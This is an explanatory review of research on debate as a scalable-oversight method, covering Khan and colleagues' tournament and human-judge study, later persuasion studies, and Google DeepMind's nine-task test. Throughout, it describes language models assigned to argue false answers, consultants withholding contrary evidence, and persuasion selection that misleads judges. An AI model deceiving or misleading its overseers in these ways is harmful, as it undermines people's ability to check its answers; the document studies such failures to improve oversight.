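These two debaters never met, so the 76% is a prediction. In the most similar actual match, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 faced GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8. The stronger debater won 82% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 75% with Claude 2.1 and 70% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an average of about 75%. As in this match, stronger judges in the tournament generally separated good debaters from bad ones more sharply.

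These ratings ignore which answer is correct. With the answer key, Khan and colleagues also gave each debater one rating for arguing the correct side and another for arguing the incorrect side:

expected win rate of A on the correct side = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's incorrect-side rating − A's correct-side rating) / 400))

The gap between a debater's two ratings measures the advantage it gets from having the correct answer. In self-play, where a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge is right whenever the correct side wins, so the formula converts the gap into a predicted judge accuracy. The predicted accuracy is 50% with no gap, 64% with a gap of 100 points, and 76% with a gap of 200. Finding that the gap grows with persuasiveness is therefore almost the same as finding that judge accuracy grows with it.

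### Two ways to strengthen an argument

The 20 debaters came from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' strength mainly with best-of-N, in which a debater writes N versions of an argument (up to 32) and the highest-scoring version enters the debate. Software first checks the quotes in each version, and a scoring model then reads the transcript with one version added at a time. Because both debaters write simultaneously, the opponent's argument for that round is not yet available, so a stock reply takes its place: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The scoring model then answers A or B, and the version's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the debater's letter. If that letter is not among the five most probable outputs, the score is −100, which in practice rules the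 version out.

In one example, a debater argues that a story's narrator does not see Gorb, an Earthman posing as an alien to get a job, as a hero. One version of the argument scores −0.00015 and another −0.048, which correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. The scoring model would have picked the debater's answer either way, but the first version was more convincing by this measure.

In the other method, critique-and-refinement, a critic model that can read the story writes several critiques of an argument, each at most 150 words. A scoring model estimates how likely each critique is to help the debater, and the debater revises its argument using the one with the highest score. Khan and colleagues sometimes combined the two methods, selecting among several arguments before the critique and among several revisions after it.

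Critiques could lead debaters on the false side to concede, because an honest critic could ask for evidence that the story did not contain. Khan and colleagues reduced these concessions by telling critics to offer constructive help for the assigned answer and telling debaters to ignore advice that would weaken their case.

Best-of-N worked better. The table shows matches between versions of GPT-4-Turbo, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

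| Debater | Opponent | Debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 16 critiques | 56.6% |
| Best-of-8 | 16 critiques | 58.6% |
| 16 critiques | Unaided | 50.4% |
| Best-of-16 | Best-of-8 | 50.4% |
| Best-of-16 | Best-of-32 | 50.5% |

Choosing among 16 critiques gave GPT-4-Turbo almost no advantage over its unaided version. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument. The gains from best-of-N also levelled off. Each match covered 291 questions with the sides swapped, which gave a standard error of about two points, so the best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 debaters were indistinguishable in these matches.

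Two other methods did less to make debaters more persuasive. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 arguments by winning human debaters, which made it stronger, but it remained weaker than Claude 2.0. Adding eight example debates to Claude 2.1's prompt raised its rating slightly, and adding 32 lowered it.

### The tournament and the self-play test

Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a four-round tournament using the Swiss system from chess, in which each round pairs players with similar records who have not yet met. This took 40 matches, compared with the 190 needed for every debater to meet every other. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions and measured how often the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, picked the correct answer.

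Debaters were more persuasive on the correct side than on the incorrect side, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When debaters argued against copies of themselves, judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating. These debates used new questions, so the trend does not depend on the questions that produced the ratings. The trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates.

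The stronger debaters' use of quotes may explain part of this. They used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker debaters more often invented or repeated quotes. A story usually contains more support for the correct answer than for the false one, so a debater that searches it more thoroughly should gain more when arguing for the correct answer.

Persuasiveness and accuracy rise together only if debaters improve through methods that work better for true answers. A tactic such as flattery should help both sides about equally. A debater that used it would win more debates against opponents that didn't, but the judge would not become more accurate when both sides used it. Khan and colleagues regard their result as weak evidence that debate between ideal players would reveal the truth.

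### Why more persuasive consultants lowered accuracy

When Khan and colleagues applied best-of-N to consultants, the judge agreed with the consultants more often. The increase was larger for those defending false answers, so the judge became less accurate.

Their explanation is that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending false ones, so selecting among many arguments let consultants on the false side find deceptive approaches that they would rarely produce in a single attempt. A simpler explanation is that consultants with the correct answer may already convince the judge almost every time, so selection can hardly improve their results, while consultants with the false answer have room to gain. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

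Part of the decline is arithmetic. Suppose half the consultants argue for the right answer and the judge agrees with consultants 90% of the time. Even if it agrees with every consultant who is right, it must also agree with 80% of those who are wrong, so its accuracy is at most (100 + 20) / 2 = 60%. At 95% agreement the limit is 55%. Khan and colleagues also added a point for the extreme case, 50% accuracy at 100% agreement, to their data before fitting the trend line for consultants.

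This makes the judge's readiness to agree important. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), of New York University, criticised it in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, pointing out that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In their own experiments, an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time before the consultants were trained to persuade it. After they fine-tuned the judge to correct this, its accuracy showed no clear relation to the consultants' skill, but training debaters by self-play still raised its accuracy by four points.

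The decline that Khan and colleagues found may therefore be specific to an overly agreeable judge. The evidence that debate and consultancy differ is stronger, because with either judge, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but not as consultants became more persuasive.

### How far the trend for debaters holds

Arnesen and colleagues also object that the direction of the trend is unclear among debaters at the level of GPT-4. This may be because the best versions of GPT-4-Turbo beat each other about half the time, so there is almost no difference in persuasiveness to compare with accuracy. The clearest differences in the tournament are between models, and Khan and colleagues found that the underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating.

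GPT-4-Turbo is more persuasive than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but it is also better at reading a long story and finding evidence in it. Higher judge accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo could therefore mean only that more capable models make more informative debaters. The better test is to vary how persuasive a single model's arguments are, as best-of-N does. Accuracy also rose with persuasiveness when Khan and colleagues looked only at the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. But the range of persuasiveness was narrow, and choosing the best of 16 arguments optimizes for persuasion far less than training a model to win does. Kenton and colleagues later found a weaker trend.

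The result also depends on which model scores the arguments. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with the GPT-4 base model as the scoring model but kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was lower and less closely related to the debaters' ratings. One possible reason is that arguments chosen to suit one model help another less. Another is that the base model chose arguments poorly because it was biased towards the first answer, in which case the new debaters may not have been more persuasive. The comparison does not show whether they were, because it reused the ratings from the original tournament, in which GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments.

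With people as judges, the ratings predicted accuracy only roughly. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and by GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). The judges were less accurate than in the experiments with GPT-4 models, which fits the trend, but their accuracy was about the same for both debaters despite the 139-point gap in the debaters' ratings.

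### One persuader without an opponent

A later study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people who hear only one side are easier to persuade of true answers than false ones. Participants answered two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions by text chat with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The study involved no hidden text and no debate.

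In the experiment comparing human and model persuaders, the adviser was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants saw the correct answer after each chat. In the fifth chat, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer and was right about half the time. The last column of the table gives judge accuracy, calculated from the two rates as for a consultancy.

| Adviser | Persuaded participants of true answers | Persuaded participants of false answers | Implied accuracy |
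|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 57.5% |

GPT-5 was more persuasive than people on both sides, but its advantage for true answers was 15 points, compared with 32 for people. This matches Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive consultants left the judge less accurate. The evidence is weak because the difference between the two advantages was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and GPT-5's own advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

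One explanation is that people are bad at arguing for things they don't believe. When human advisers had to argue against their own first answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for it, the rates were 56% and 43%. Human advisers also conceded in 6% of all their conversations, while GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702. The older GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in their other experiments, conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a false answer to the same questions.

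If true answers are more persuasive because models are reluctant to defend falsehoods, that advantage could shrink as models more reliably follow instructions to argue for false answers. This would be a problem for debate too, since Khan and colleagues also used models that tended to concede. Arguing for the correct answer gave their more persuasive debaters a larger advantage, which is evidence against this worry for the models they tested, but none of those models was trained to deceive.

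The advantage of arguing for a true answer also depended on how confident participants were. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from four experiments in which a model disagreed with the participant. The models persuaded participants 81% of the time when arguing for true answers and 71% of the time when arguing for false ones. The estimated advantage for true answers was about one point among participants who were 50% confident in their original answer and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Most of the difference came from participants who were confidently right and therefore hard to mislead.

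A judge in a hidden-text task has no such knowledge. This may be why consultancy helped so little in those tasks, and why an opponent who has read the story can help more.

Jones and colleagues raise another problem that also applies to debate. A model arguing for a true answer is usually also arguing for the answer it would give if asked neutrally, so its advantage may come from believing the answer rather than from the answer being true. GPT-4-Turbo rarely got a QuALITY question wrong when it could read the story, so in nearly all of the debates the correct side was probably also the side the model believed. The tournament therefore cannot show whether the correct side would keep its advantage on questions that the debaters get wrong. There is some encouraging evidence from human advisers, who were at least as persuasive when defending true answers that they had first got wrong.

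## The same debates judged by people

The judges in the tournament were language models, which trusted lone consultants too readily and were overconfident. Khan and colleagues also tested whether debate helps people, who were the judges in the original proposal. Trained annotators judged debates and consultancies by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection, and were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when answering directly. In 2026, another team tested people on questions with no hidden text and found a smaller gain, which most model judges did not show.

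### Choosing judges without an answer key

Khan and colleagues hired 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a platform that recruits annotators by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. During a week of training, each annotator judged 24 debates and consultancies about articles from the magazine *Slate*. These used some of QuALITY's easier questions, and the annotators saw the correct answer after every verdict. The next week, they judged 24 more about the harder science-fiction stories, without feedback.

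The researchers then kept 21 of the 30 annotators. They removed the quarter who agreed least with the consensus, along with anyone who wrote poor explanations. They did not use the correct answers to decide, because a supervisor would not have an answer key for questions that nobody can yet answer. When they checked afterwards, ranking the annotators by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement. This method depends on most annotators being right most of the time. If a false argument had fooled the majority, the method would have favoured the people who were fooled.

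Over the next five weeks, the judges gave 2,362 verdicts in seven trial experiments while the researchers adjusted the prompts, word limits and debaters. The main test took another four weeks and used 47 questions, each about a story new to the judges. It produced 953 verdicts, close to the 987 that 21 people would give by each answering every question once.

Debate and consultancy each had a static and an interactive version, which made four conditions. Judges in the static version read a finished transcript before deciding, while those in the interactive version could write a question or comment between rounds. Consultancy always includes questions from the judge, so GPT-4-Turbo asked them in static consultancy. The software varied which judges saw a question in which condition, and it generated a new transcript each time, even when two people judged the same question. Judges stated their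 confidence in each answer in steps of five percentage points, up to 95%, and could not choose 50%.

### Accuracy in the four conditions

The table combines the static and interactive versions for people and repeats the model judges' scores for comparison.

| Condition | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People judged significantly more accurately with debate than with consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). The interactive result only just reaches significance, and if the test treated the verdicts as independent, the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies, because the same 21 people answered the same 47 questions.

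Debate added 28 points over direct answering for both people and models. Consultancy added 18 points for people but only six for models, so debate's lead over consultancy was smaller for people.

The 60% for direct answering comes from a separate experiment with 480 verdicts on 24 other questions. Its standard error could be between two and ten points, depending on how often the judges made the same mistakes. Even with a standard error of ten points, the 28-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

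It is also unclear how much of the gap to full-text accuracy debate recovered, because Khan and colleagues did not test people who had read the stories. They used the 89% from the original QuALITY tests as a lower bound, since they had filtered their questions more strictly. If full-text accuracy is 89%, debate recovered 28 of 29 points, or 97%. If careful readers would score 100% on these questions, it recovered 28 of 40, or 70%.

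Judges were equally accurate in static debates and in interactive ones, where they could ask questions. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to direct the debaters towards points the judges were unsure about. One possible reason is that an opponent with access to the story already knows which claims to challenge. The result is convenient for supervision because a person can read a finished transcript without waiting for the debaters to reply.

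Accuracy also varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy. Most of the variation in consultancy came from cases where the consultant defended the wrong answer. When the consultant defended the right answer, accuracy varied about as little as in debate. A supervisor who relies on consultancy therefore needs to choose judges more carefully.

### Confidence and pooled verdicts

A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels. Khan and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Human judges had better (lower) scores after debates than after consultancies. After debates they were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than they expected.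 GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when it judged the same transcripts.

The judges had some training in reporting their confidence. At first, the researchers showed them a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many judges thought the best strategy was to be as confident as possible every time. The researchers then removed the score and had everyone spend an hour or two on a calibration exercise from the forecasting site Metaculus. Untrained people might not report their confidence as usefully.

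In static debate, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Since overall accuracy was 88%, the accuracy of the discarded verdicts must have been about:

(88 − 0.65 × 94) / 0.35 ≈ 77%

Out of every 100 verdicts, this removes about eight of the 12 errors, but also about 27 correct answers. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence cut-off.

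Pooling the judges' verdicts avoids discarding questions. Between four and eight people judged each question in each condition, and Khan and colleagues compared several ways of combining their answers. The best were adding up the confidence judges assigned to each answer and doing the same after squaring the confidences. These methods raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. With only 47 questions, 98% is all but one correct, so the differences within that range are tiny.

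The judges' mistakes seem to have been largely independent. If three judges are each right 88% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right 96% of the time. But each judge had read a different debate, so pooling their votes also averaged out differences between the debates. Khan and colleagues could not tell whether the gain came from correcting careless judges or from compensating for debates in which the honest side had argued badly. If it came from compensating for bad debates, pooling the votes of several people who had read the same transcript would help less.

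The same issue affects consultancy. Pooling people's judgments also made it more accurate, although majority voting had not helped GPT-4-Turbo when it judged a single consultancy several times. The software chose at random which answer the consultant defended to each person, so a pool usually combined people who had heard the right answer defended with people who had heard the wrong one defended, which partly recreates a debate.

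### Why judges chose the wrong answer

The judges were wrong in 161 of the 953 cases (12% of debates and 22% of consultancies). Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of these cases, along with the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and recorded what contributed to each error. The table gives the main causes. An error can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

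| Cause | Wrong consultancy verdicts | Wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| Judge accepted the consultant's claim without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed evidence in it | 11% | 25% |
| Honest side chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| Honest debater did not properly answer the opponent | – | 26% |
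| Quotes could not easily demonstrate the correct answer | 5% | 26% |

In consultancy, the usual problem was missing evidence. A consultant defending a false answer quoted passages that seemed to support it and left out the ones that refuted it. When the judge asked about contrary evidence, the consultant produced none. An honest consultant would also produce none if the story contained nothing against its answer, so the judge could not tell them apart.

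In debate, the opponent has read the story and has a reason to supply the missing passage. Most errors occurred when the opponent didn't supply it. Often the story contained a quote that would have settled the question, but the honest debater never used it or repeated an old quote instead. In a survey during the trial period, 13 of the 16 judges who replied said they based their decisions mostly on quotes.

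Michael and colleagues had found the same two main causes with human debaters, which makes this explanation more credible. But Khan and colleagues knew the correct answers when they classified the errors, and they examined only wrong verdicts. Honest debaters may also have chosen poor quotes in many debates that judges got right. If so, poor quotes would explain fewer than 67% of the errors.

### Weaker debaters

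People were less accurate when they judged debates by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which fits the trend that Khan and colleagues found with model judges. The test produced 519 verdicts, including some on consultancies, where both models were also less persuasive to people than GPT-4-Turbo.

The trend is hard to see among the GPT-4 debaters. The trial experiments began with GPT-4 debaters that did not select among arguments, then moved to GPT-4-Turbo with various forms of selection. Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% throughout, and was 88% in the main test, which used the strongest debaters. Each experiment used different questions, so small improvements could have gone unnoticed. Still, the evidence that persuasive debaters help people judge correctly comes from comparing different models, which also differ in how well they read the stories.

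The trials are better evidence that debate's lead over consultancy is robust. Debate was ahead in every experiment that included both, even as the prompts, models and word limits changed. It was still ahead in the trial where researchers first gave consultants twice the debaters' word limit, to check that debate's lead wasn't just due to longer transcripts.

These results come from 21 judges and one kind of task. The judges were well paid, had weeks of practice and were chosen by a process that favoured careful writing. The questions had undisputed answers in short stories, and software checked the quotes. The results show that careful people can use debate to answer questions about a text they have not read. They provide much less evidence about untrained people, or about disputes in which no one checks the evidence.

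### People and models without a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, tested people recruited online and a range of weaker models as judges in October 2026. They judged debates between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. The debaters had no source text, and no software checked their claims.

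One question concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The correct answer is that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The incorrect answer is that the government funded early research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. In the debate, one side points out that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976, and the other insists that no one had built a reliable supersonic airliner. A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle this, but anyone else has to decide which debater to believe.

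People often have opinions on such subjects before they read any arguments, so Carro and colleagues measured these opinions first. Participants chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that they do not. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, removing some responses at random where necessary. Participants then answered the specific question, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again, so each person's first answer serves as their direct-answering baseline. Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy.

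Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and switches in the two directions almost cancelled out. Consultancy nevertheless raised average confidence from 57% to 73%, more than debate did.

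The headline gain of 16 points is probably too high. In two other conditions, participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other people or with models. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three conditions, the 324 participants' accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. About ten points is a better estimate of the gain, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

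The advantage over consultancy is less certain. After a debate, the combined group was ten points more accurate than the consultancy group, but the standard error of that difference is about six points.

Even after a debate, these participants were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 88% for the judges of Khan and colleagues. The lack of verified quotes, the lack of training and the deliberate inclusion of people with false beliefs probably explain part of the difference. Confidence was also less useful for identifying correct answers. In a sample that combined two of the debate conditions, keeping only answers with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 74%, while Khan and colleagues reached 94% with the same cut-off.

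Pooling participants' votes improved accuracy only after they had read the debate. Carro and colleagues grouped participants in threes and weighted their votes by confidence. Before the debate, the groups were right 45.8% of the time, no better than the 48.5% for individuals. After the debate, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for individuals. Discussion between participants made them more confident but no more accurate.

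Unlike the human judges, the model judges could already answer most of the questions correctly. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers did not assign them a belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (main debate condition) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
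| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. A model that starts at 90% accuracy has little room to improve and can still be misled by a debate. All but the smallest model ended up far more accurate than the people, so the paper's title describes how judges changed their answers, not how accurate they were.

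To make the models more comparable to people, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold either a true or a false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, while people who really held false beliefs improved from 20% to 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 4% to 20% with a false belief, and its overall accuracy rose significantly, as did GPT-4o's. These results contradict the general claim about weaker models in the paper's title.

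The instruction makes the comparison hard to interpret. Under it, the model had to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view, but also change its answer if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its false answer may have been following the first part of the instruction. It may also have been able to give the correct answer all along, unlike a person who believes the false one.

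In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, both people and models did better with debate than with consultancy on hidden-text questions, which supports using models in place of human judges for that comparison. Models were a poor guide to other aspects of human judging. They gained much less from a consultant than people did, became less accurate when they could question the debaters, and were overconfident where people were underconfident. On the 2026 questions, debate helped some models and hurt others. Kenton and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues used model judges, so the size of the effects they found may not carry over to people, especially on questions where the judge already knows something about the answer.

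## Google DeepMind's test on nine tasks

In early 2024, nearly all the evidence that debate beats direct answering came from the QuALITY stories, where the judge's main handicap was not being able to read the text. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues presented a broader test at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They had two doubts about QuALITY. First, Khan and colleagues' judges did best when they saw only quotes, which suggests that the verification software mattered more than the arguments. People supervising a superhuman model may not have such a tool. Second, extra rounds did not help those judges, so the task may offer little reward for pointing out flaws in an opponent's case. Kenton and colleagues therefore added questions in mathematics, logic and science on which the judge sees everything the debaters see and is at a disadvantage only if it is the less capable model.

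### Nine tasks in three groups

Every question in the nine tasks has two possible answers, one of them correct. In three tasks, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, and their quotes from it are verified, as in the task Khan and colleagues used. The five closed tasks have no hidden text, and in the last task the debaters and the judge see the same pictures.

| Group | Task | Questions | The two answers |
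|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY | Science-fiction stories | The 400 two-option questions of Khan and colleagues |
| Hidden text | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on Wikipedia articles | True and false |
| Hidden text | GPQA-extractive | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics, with an expert's explanation as the text | The correct option and a random wrong one |
| Closed | GPQA | The same science questions without the explanation | The correct option and a random wrong one |
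| Closed | MMLU | School and college subjects | The correct option and a random wrong one |
| Closed | TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods | The correct option and a random wrong one |
| Closed | GSM8K | School mathematics problems | A program with the right output and one with a wrong output |
| Closed | PrOntoQA | Logic puzzles | A correct chain of reasoning and a copy with its statements negated |
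| Images | MMMU | College-level questions with pictures | The correct option and a random wrong one |

Google DeepMind chose the wrong options at random except on QuALITY, because Khan and colleagues had already cut those questions to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

The judge depends less on the debaters in BoolQ than in QuALITY, since a language model may have already learned the facts in training. For example, a judge that has learned some anatomy doesn't need the debaters' arguments to decide whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. According to the article, the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. The debater on the false side argues that the cystic duct is therefore part of the common bile duct, which makes them the same. The software marks this debater's quote as unverified because it joins pieces of two sentences with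 an ellipsis. The opposing debater uses the same passage to argue that the ducts are separate.

In a mathematics problem that Kenton and colleagues use as an illustration, Joy can read 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The 120 pages make 15 batches of 8, which take 15 × 20 = 300 minutes, or 5 hours. The judge chooses between two short computer programs instead of two numbers. A program that didn't convert minutes into hours, for example, would return 300 and count as wrong. To produce the programs, the researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, write 32 for each problem and then ran them to see which gave the right result. The wrong programs therefore contain mistakes that a language model made. Gemini 1.0 Pro is also one of the judges, so on this task it chooses between two of its own attempts.

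A PrOntoQA puzzle lists premises, such as "Fae is a cat", "Every cat is a carnivore" and "No carnivore is herbivorous", and asks whether a conclusion, such as "Fae is not herbivorous", is true. The correct answer gives the steps from the premises to the conclusion that the statement is true. Kenton and colleagues made the incorrect answer by swapping "is" and "is not", so it might include the false step "Fae is not a cat". A judge can find the error without outside knowledge by comparing each step with the premises, and a debater can point out which step to check, so debate should help on this task if it helps with reasoning at all.

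### The debaters and the four judges

Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each task, 1,152 in all, and made about five million calls to language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, played the debaters and the consultant in the main experiments. The weakest of the four judges was Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were better and roughly equal. The strongest judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, which had less information than the debaters on the hidden-text tasks but no disadvantage on the others. It was the only judge that could process images.

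Each debate lasted three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote at the same time. Each debater produced four versions of its argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. The judge stated its answer without reasoning first, both in debates and in the baselines. This makes the comparison more even than in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where only the full-text judge had to answer without reasoning first.

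The comparison with consultancy is less even. Consultants and debaters both had a limit of 150 words a turn, so the judge read about half as much argument in a consultancy. Khan and colleagues doubled the consultant's limit to prevent this, and debate still did better, so the effect is probably small. Kenton and colleagues also describe best-of-4 selection only for debaters. They adapted their prompts from Khan and colleagues, so again only the consultant was prompted to put winning above honesty.

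### Results by group and judge

On the hidden-text tasks, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or when answering directly. Gemma 7B was no more accurate after a debate than when answering directly. Debate's advantage on QuALITY therefore extends to other kinds of text and to debaters from another company.

But every judge was most accurate when it read the article itself. Even Gemma 7B was more accurate with the article than with two Gemini 1.5 Pro debaters quoting it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a judge that can use the information directly should do so.

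GPQA-extractive is unusual in this group because its hidden text explains the correct answer. This makes the full-text baseline very hard to match, and it makes the honest debater's job easy, since it can quote an expert's solution. A gain on this task shows that debaters can pass on an answer someone has already worked out, but supervising a model on an unsolved problem would require more than that.

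The table compares debate with direct answering for each judge.

| Judge | Hidden-text tasks | Closed tasks | Image task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The p-values come from a permutation test. For each question, the researchers randomly swapped the judge's results under the two protocols, repeated this 10,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled data gave a difference as large as the real one. For GPT-3.5 on closed tasks, about 3.7% of the shuffles did.

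Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges for closed tasks, and describe the benefit of debate there as small or absent. This seems fair, though one p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence of even a small benefit. If debate made no difference to either judge and the two tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975).

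The result also depends on excluding the other two judges. Excluding Gemini 1.5 Pro makes sense, since it is the same model as the debaters and sees the same material. There is less reason to exclude Gemma 7B. Kenton and colleagues think it was too weak to learn much from either protocol, which may be true. But people supervising a superhuman model could also be far less capable than the debaters, and debate would have to work for them.

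On closed tasks, all the judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate after debate than with no help, so consultancy must have lowered their accuracy even more. Debate may therefore have beaten consultancy on these tasks mainly because an opponent limits how much a judge's deference reduces its accuracy.

Some judges did resist a consultant on a closed question. In a printed example from TruthfulQA, the question is how long ago a computer program first beat a professional at Go. The consultant has to defend 1996. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, asks which program won and against whom. The consultant names the program Handtalk but gives no opponent or source. The judge points out that the consultant has retreated from a specific claim to a vague one, and chooses the correct answer, 2016. The judge had mentioned the AlphaGo program's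 more famous victory in its first question, so it may have known the answer from the start. A judge without this knowledge could still have noticed the evasion, but an honest consultant with a poor memory for sources might have sounded much the same.

The paper is inconsistent about the image task. According to the main text, consultancy was significantly worse than the other protocols on this task, but according to an appendix, the difference between debate and consultancy was significant except on images. The revised version of July 2024 still contains both statements. The appendix plausibly attributes the lack of significance to the image group having only one task. With 128 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about four percentage points, compared with about two for the 640 closed questions. The claim that debate beats consultancy "across all tasks" is therefore well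 supported for hidden-text and closed tasks but uncertain for images.

### Changes to the set-up

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the results depended on details of the procedure. Most changes made little difference, including some that had affected Khan and colleagues' results.

Cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Khan and colleagues found the same for debate on QuALITY, but their judges were more accurate in longer consultancies. The new result is more troubling for debate than theirs because it also covers logic and mathematics, where debaters could use a reply to point out a specific mistake. Kenton and colleagues call it a mildly negative sign and suggest that debaters might learn to use later rounds if they were trained to win.

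Letting the second debater read the first's argument before replying gave it the last word but did not significantly change the judge's accuracy either. This test used debaters without best-of-4 selection.

Choosing the best of four arguments instead of using the first did not consistently make the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues could not obtain the probabilities that Khan and colleagues had used for this selection, so they showed their debater model all four arguments and asked for the most persuasive. They also thought it more principled to compare the arguments with each other than with a stock reply. Their method may select less well, and it had only four candidates to choose from, compared with Khan and colleagues' 16. However, it raised the debater's Elo rating, which suggests that the selected arguments were more persuasive but did not help the judge find the truth. Best-of-N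 selection approximates training a debater to win but takes less compute, so this result is also weak evidence against debate as a training method.

Adding six worked examples to the judge's prompt did not consistently help, whereas in Khan and colleagues' experiments examples had helped GPT-4-Turbo but not GPT-3.5-Turbo. The results may differ partly because the judges differed in ability. On QuALITY, GPQA-extractive and GSM8K, Gemma 7B failed to give usable answers when judging debates with the examples in its prompt, probably because the prompt was too long for it.

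Asking the judge to reason before answering either made no significant difference or lowered its accuracy. This surprised Kenton and colleagues, who suggest that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning relies less on the better reasoning of the debaters. If so, supervisors face a trade-off, because a judge that relies more on the debaters gains more from their ability but is easier to mislead when both sides argue well.

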